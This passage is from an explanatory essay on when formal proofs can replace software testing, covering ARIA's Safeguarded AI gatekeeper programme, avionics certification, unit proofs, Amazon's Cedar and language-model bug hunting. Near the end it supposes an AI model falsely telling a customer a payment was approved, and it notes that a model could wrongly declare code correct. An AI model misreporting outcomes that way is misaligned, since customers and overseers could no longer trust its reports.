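As with wrong facts in the policy algebra, the chance that the world model is wrong must be added to the proved limit. If that chance is one in 1,000 and the proved limit is one in a billion, the guarantee is about one in 1,000. To show that the model is almost certainly right, people would have to compare it with the world for a very long time, the problem Butler and Finelli described for flight software.

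The critics therefore seem right to doubt that proofs could rule out harm to people from a powerful AI system acting in the world. Their arguments are much weaker against proofs of narrow properties of machines, and they expect formal verification to remain useful for software.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has moved away from the physical world. The project, which ARIA backs with £59 million, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

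In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a new organisation for the machine learning part of the Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration became a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

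ARIA later also dropped the second funding round for physical applications, although the first-round projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, will run to their planned end. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient partly because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight cybersecurity projects that the agency is funding, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for this work, with about £2.5 to £3.5 million for each team. Teams must state which attacks their proofs cover and what those proofs assume, and ARIA has a separate partner attack every verified system. The programme ends in 2027.

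ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of world models, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But the programme now works mainly on software, where a formal model can closely match the real system, so it is unlikely to settle the dispute about the physical world. The closest precedent, an American military programme called HACMS, also concerned software. Its systems with verified components, including a helicopter that could carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. This was strong evidence about hacking, but not about whether the helicopter was safe from crashing.

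### Which failures can testing catch?

Tests work best at the interfaces between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focused on these interfaces and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Verification had made testing easier because they did not need to test the proved protocols. Tests also catch large rounding errors, faulty models that behave differently from the program in common situations, and verifiers that certify networks with known counterexamples.

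Tests can expose a wrong specification only if the test oracle doesn't come from that specification. Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting program only as "the output is in order" and generates the tests from that sentence. A program that always returns an empty list would pass both the proof and the tests. A colleague who enters 3, 1, 3 and expects 1, 3, 3 would notice the mistake.

Neither proof nor testing reliably catches a rare failure that lies outside the formal model. The Pentium's division fault was such a failure for anyone who verified only software. Another example is a network that misclassifies a picture because one type of chip adds numbers in a different order. Once engineers know about such a gap, they can close it with a proof that covers the chip or the rounding.

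A misunderstanding that everyone shares is harder to fix. If nobody at the shop has thought of a customer who asks for three refunds of 90 euros, the specification will permit all three, the testers won't try them, and any tester who did would mark the payments as correct. The same applies when the world changes after the proof and the tests, for example when a new law entitles customers to refunds that the old rule blocks. In either case, somebody has to notice from complaints or losses that the rule is wrong.

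## When can proof take the place of testing?

Aircraft manufacturers may already replace some tests with proofs. Airliner software must meet a standard called DO-178C, which lists objectives that developers must show they have reached. Traditionally, they have done this mostly by testing. A supplement published with the standard in 2011, DO-333, lets them use formal methods as the main evidence for many of those objectives. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains the supplement and reports on formal verification at Airbus and Dassault. Ledinot works for Dassault, another author works for Airbus, and Moy works for a company that sells proof tools, so the companies are reporting their own favourable results.

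### What DO-333 requires instead of tests

DO-178C has high-level requirements, such as "the program is never in error state E1", and low-level requirements, which define what a single function computes from its inputs. Developers must check both kinds with normal and abnormal inputs, and under DO-333 they can use proofs to do so.

Testers must also measure how much of the code their tests have run. A line that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four activities:

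- Developers prove every requirement, and they list and justify each assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition.
- They show that no output depends on data that the design doesn't provide for.
- They search for code that serves no requirement, which they must do by review or some other non-formal method.

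For the second activity, a program can check that the listed cases leave no gaps. But Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

Proofs usually concern source code, so developers also have to show that the compiler preserved what they proved. They must still run the finished program on the aircraft's own computer to confirm that the software and hardware work together. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, expect that the standard will always require this. They also note that a new aircraft often has a new computer as well as new software, and that large software test campaigns reveal hardware faults early. If proofs replaced all of those tests, engineers would find the hardware faults later.

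The proof tool itself has to pass tests. Before Airbus could use its tools' output as evidence, it had to run the tools on representative cases and confirm that they gave the expected results.

### Airbus's unit proofs

A unit test runs one function on chosen inputs. Airbus replaces this with what it calls a *unit proof*. During the design phase, an engineer writes down in logic what must be true before and after the function runs. Once someone has written the function in C, a tool tries to prove that it meets this description for all permitted inputs.

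Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus replaced tests with unit proof for the A380 in 2002, using a tool called Caveat, and that DO-333 documents the case. The A400M and A350 followed. The older version of the standard did not provide for this, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method.

According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the additional checks on the compiler, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change. They give no figures for Airbus. Dassault's figures come from a related use, proving that the flight control software of its Falcon jets stays within certain limits when inputs are abnormal. An expert took about a month to set up these proofs, while engineers had previously taken about a month to analyse the limits by hand for every release. Dassault therefore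 saved nothing on the first release and roughly a month on each later one. This is good evidence that proofs can be reused, but it isn't evidence about replacing tests, because Dassault had never tested these conditions, which it considered expensive and inconclusive to test.

If a programmer writes a function that calls another and misunderstands what the second one does, Airbus's unit proofs won't reveal the mistake, because they cover each function separately. Airbus kept its integration tests, which run the functions together, and began developing a method for proving groups of functions jointly.

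In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe a later Airbus process that combines proof and testing. Engineers write each function's requirements once, in a formal language. A program then translates them into either a statement to prove or a test oracle, and a configuration file ensures that every function gets one or the other. Proof works for ordinary C code, but assembly code and unusual C code need tests. For the tested functions, the formal tools also check that the requirements cover all cases and work out which inputs can reach each function, so that testers can ignore the rest.

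Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. The proof and the test oracle come from the same formal requirement, so reviews and integration tests have to catch any error in that requirement.

### Trained networks in aircraft

DO-333 works well for handwritten code because engineers can trace each part of the code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a trained network. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new forms of certification for systems in which perception and control are closely linked, such as an autopilot that steers by camera images.

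Regulators have so far been cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that treats formal methods as one possible way to show, for example, that small changes to a network's input do not change its output much. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had tried these methods on a network that predicts how long a bearing will last. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap, also from 2024, sets out principles and planned work. DO-333 gives manufacturers a general way to replace tests of code with proofs, but neither document does this for trained networks. A manufacturer could probably use a proof to support a narrow claim about a small network, but would have to agree on the details with the regulator, as Airbus once did for unit proofs.

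### How many bugs do unit proofs find?

Outside aviation, "unit proof" often means something weaker. A solver checks a function for all inputs that fit a set of assumptions, but only up to a fixed number of loop repetitions and a fixed data size. If the limit is three repetitions, the solver won't detect an error in the fourth.

Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, measured how well unit proofs find memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. One researcher put back 89 errors that developers had fixed in four operating systems for small devices. Other researchers, who knew which functions were faulty but not what the faults were, wrote 73 unit proofs.

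The proofs exposed 66 of the 89 errors (74 per cent), and another 8 after the researchers raised the limits or included more of the surrounding code. They missed the other 15, in 10 cases because the solver ran out of memory. The proofs also revealed 19 previously unknown errors, most of them reads past the end of a block of memory.

In the study by Amusuo and colleagues, the median proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and covered 185 lines of code. The paper gives the average writing time as 87 minutes in one place and 82 in another. These times come from the last 21 proofs, after the researchers had practised on 52, and leave out setting up each operating system. The paper cites an earlier report from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in which a new engineer needed a month for 1,500 lines. At the median speed, 1,500 lines would take about ten hours. Practice may explain part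 of the difference, and the AWS engineers also had to agree on their assumptions with the developers.

FreeRTOS, one of the four systems, already had unit proofs written by its own engineers. In one of them, a mistaken assumption fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value, so the proof covered only 11 per cent of the function's code. DO-333 would have required someone to justify that assumption. Measuring which lines the solver reached would also have exposed the mistake, so the old coverage measurement can still be useful for proofs.

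The study didn't test the same functions, so it can't show whether proofs found more errors than tests would have. Memory errors are also convenient to check for because nobody has to write a specification for them. For example, the rule that a program must not read past the end of a list is the same for every program.

### A proved model and a tested program

Amazon's Cedar is a language for authorization rules, such as "support staff may view orders". Its developers wanted both proofs and a fast program in ordinary code, so they wrote two versions. One is a compact model in Lean. They proved, for example, that the model denies a request unless some rule permits it, and that one rule forbidding a request overrides any rules permitting it. The production version is written in Rust.

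To check that the two versions agree, a program generates random rules and requests, sends them to both and reports any difference. McCann tested the governance operator in much the same way. Some parts of Cedar, such as the code that reads the text of a rule, have no model, so the developers test general properties instead, for instance that writing out a rule and reading it back gives the same rule.

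In a 2024 paper on how they built Cedar, Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported that proofs led them to four bugs and random tests to 21. The four found through proof were all in the validator, which checks rules for certain errors before anyone uses them. The tests ran on much more code, including parts that had no model, so the higher count doesn't mean that testing is the better method. Each method also finds bugs that the other can't. Tests that compare two versions can't reveal a mistake that both contain, and a proof about the model can't reveal a typing error in the Rust code.

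Testing can find bugs that remain after a successful proof, as it did in a library for zip files. The library's developers had proved in Lean that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the library's own code. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such errors is below about three in 100 million for inputs like these. The tests did find two bugs, both in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The blog kirancodes.me traces the other to the code that reads a zip file's header. The header of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

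### When nobody has stated the rule

Many programs have rules that their programmers know but have not written down. A *logic bug* breaks such a rule without causing a crash, for example when an image decoder returns the wrong colours. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs.

The researchers collected 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite, and gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code. In half of the trials they also told it which rule the bug broke. The model had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It had found the bug if one of those inputs gave different results in the faulty and the corrected version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

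| Method | Bugs found with the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

In symbolic execution, a solver works out which inputs would make the program take a particular path. An informal correctness proof is an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, and a step that doesn't work may point to a bug. No proof checker confirms the argument, but this doesn't matter much when a language model is looking for bugs, because an input that triggers the bug is enough evidence. It would matter if the model found no bug and declared the code correct, since its argument could contain a mistake. The experiment didn't measure how often that happens, so its results don't justify skipping tests when a language model has written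 a convincing argument.

Knowing the rule made much more difference than the choice between the two best methods. Without the rule, informal proofs missed 13 bugs that they had found with it, and code review missed nine more than before. Current models seem to find it harder to work out what a program is supposed to do than to notice that the program doesn't do it. A model that picks the wrong rule may give a valid argument that the code obeys it. Code review's lead of three bugs in the trials without the rule is too small to conclude much from.

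Some of the models may have remembered the bugs from their training data. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recognised at least eight of the ten that had become public by 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. In code review without the rule, the newest model, Mythos 5.2, found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve. Memory may partly explain why it found a larger share of the twelve, but it can't explain how it found the five that no model recognised.

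Informal proofs also uncovered more than 100 new bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the operating system's core, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. Both have an unusually clear rule that any program they accept must be safe in a defined sense. This fits the results in the table.

One way to deal with the missing rules is to have the model write down its guesses. In a system called Code-Augur, an agent that judges a piece of code secure must add the assumptions behind that judgement to the code as checks, and a fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate them. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that this method finds 34 to 370 per cent more bugs than the leading agents find without it. Fuzzing did badly in Anthropic's comparison even when the model had the rule. Code-Augur's fuzzer may do better because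 it gets credit for inputs that come close to violating a check, though the two projects used different sets of bugs. A violated check can mean that either the code or the guess is wrong, and somebody has to decide which.

### Conditions for replacing a test

These cases suggest four conditions under which a proof can replace a test.

Proof can take the place of testing only if the property to be proved is precise. Airbus writes its low-level requirements in logic, and memory safety has a definition that applies to every program. Where there is no such rule, as in half of Anthropic's trials, there is nothing definite to prove.

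The formal model must also match the running system closely enough for the property in question. A single false assumption can make a proof nearly worthless, as the packet length in FreeRTOS shows. Engineers can support the match by comparing the model with the program on random inputs, as Cedar's developers do, or by using a formally verified compiler. In the first case the proof still depends on tests, but they only check whether two programs give the same answer, which is a much simpler question.

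The third condition is a stable interface. Every proof depends on an assumption about the component's inputs, and that assumption must remain true when other parts of the system change. The safest assumption is a very weak one, such as that the language model may send the shop's payment software any text. If the proof also assumes that the bank's software replies in a certain format, an update to that software can invalidate the proof.

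Finally, people must be able to reuse the work. A proof that covers many combinations, or that a tool can rerun after each change, can be worth the effort when a proof for a single version may not be. Reuse can fail even if the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The latest version of the proof tool searches differently and could no longer find the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had postponed it for years before giving the job to an AI agent. He found the agent effective, largely because the code already contained much of the reasoning. He is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells the tool.

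If the property is vague or the model is inaccurate, even a cheap proof doesn't give the assurance that the tests gave. If the interface changes often or the work can't be reused, the proof may be good when it is finished but will go out of date unless someone pays to maintain it.

### Five cases

The table applies the conditions to five parts of AI systems.

| What to check | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
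| Which tools a workflow may use | Proof, with a few tests of the connections | The property is exact, and one algebraic proof covers every permitted combination. Tests have to confirm that no tool can be reached without going through the framework. |
| Whether the order of controls matters | Proof if the controls only approve or block; otherwise both | The laws for such controls involve a handful of possible responses. Controls that change an action depend on prices and other live data, which a formal model may get wrong. |
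| A small network that controls a machine | Both | A verifier can cover a whole range of numerical inputs. Sensors, rounding and the machine itself need tests, and retraining usually requires a new proof. |
| Library code written by AI | Both | Freedom from crashes is a precise property, and a tool can recheck the proof. Tests are needed for unproved parts, for the supporting software and for any purpose that nobody specified. |
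| A language model's honesty | Testing | Nobody has defined the property in terms of the model's numbers, and the network is far too large for current verifiers. |

For tool permissions, the proof replaces almost all the tests a company would otherwise run on combinations. The number of remaining tests doesn't grow with the number of combinations, because the company needs to check each tool's connection to the framework only once per version.

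The control network is the least settled case. For networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, a proof can replace simulated encounters as evidence that the advice follows a few specific rules. Simulation and flight tests are still needed to check whether following those rules keeps aircraft apart, because that depends on pilots, radar and weather. Larger networks that read camera images usually lack such precise rules.

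For library code, the amount of testing that proof can replace depends on how much of the code's purpose someone has specified. If a company uses one of the libraries for which Anthropic turned fuzz tests into proofs, it could reasonably stop fuzzing the proved entry points for crashes under the stated conditions. It would still have to test whether an unpacked file has the right contents, unless someone had proved that too, as the developers of the zip library did.

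An assistant's honesty has to be tested, but a designer can reduce how much depends on it. If the shop's payment software checks only its own records for approvals, an assistant that falsely tells a customer a payment was approved may annoy the customer but can't release the money.
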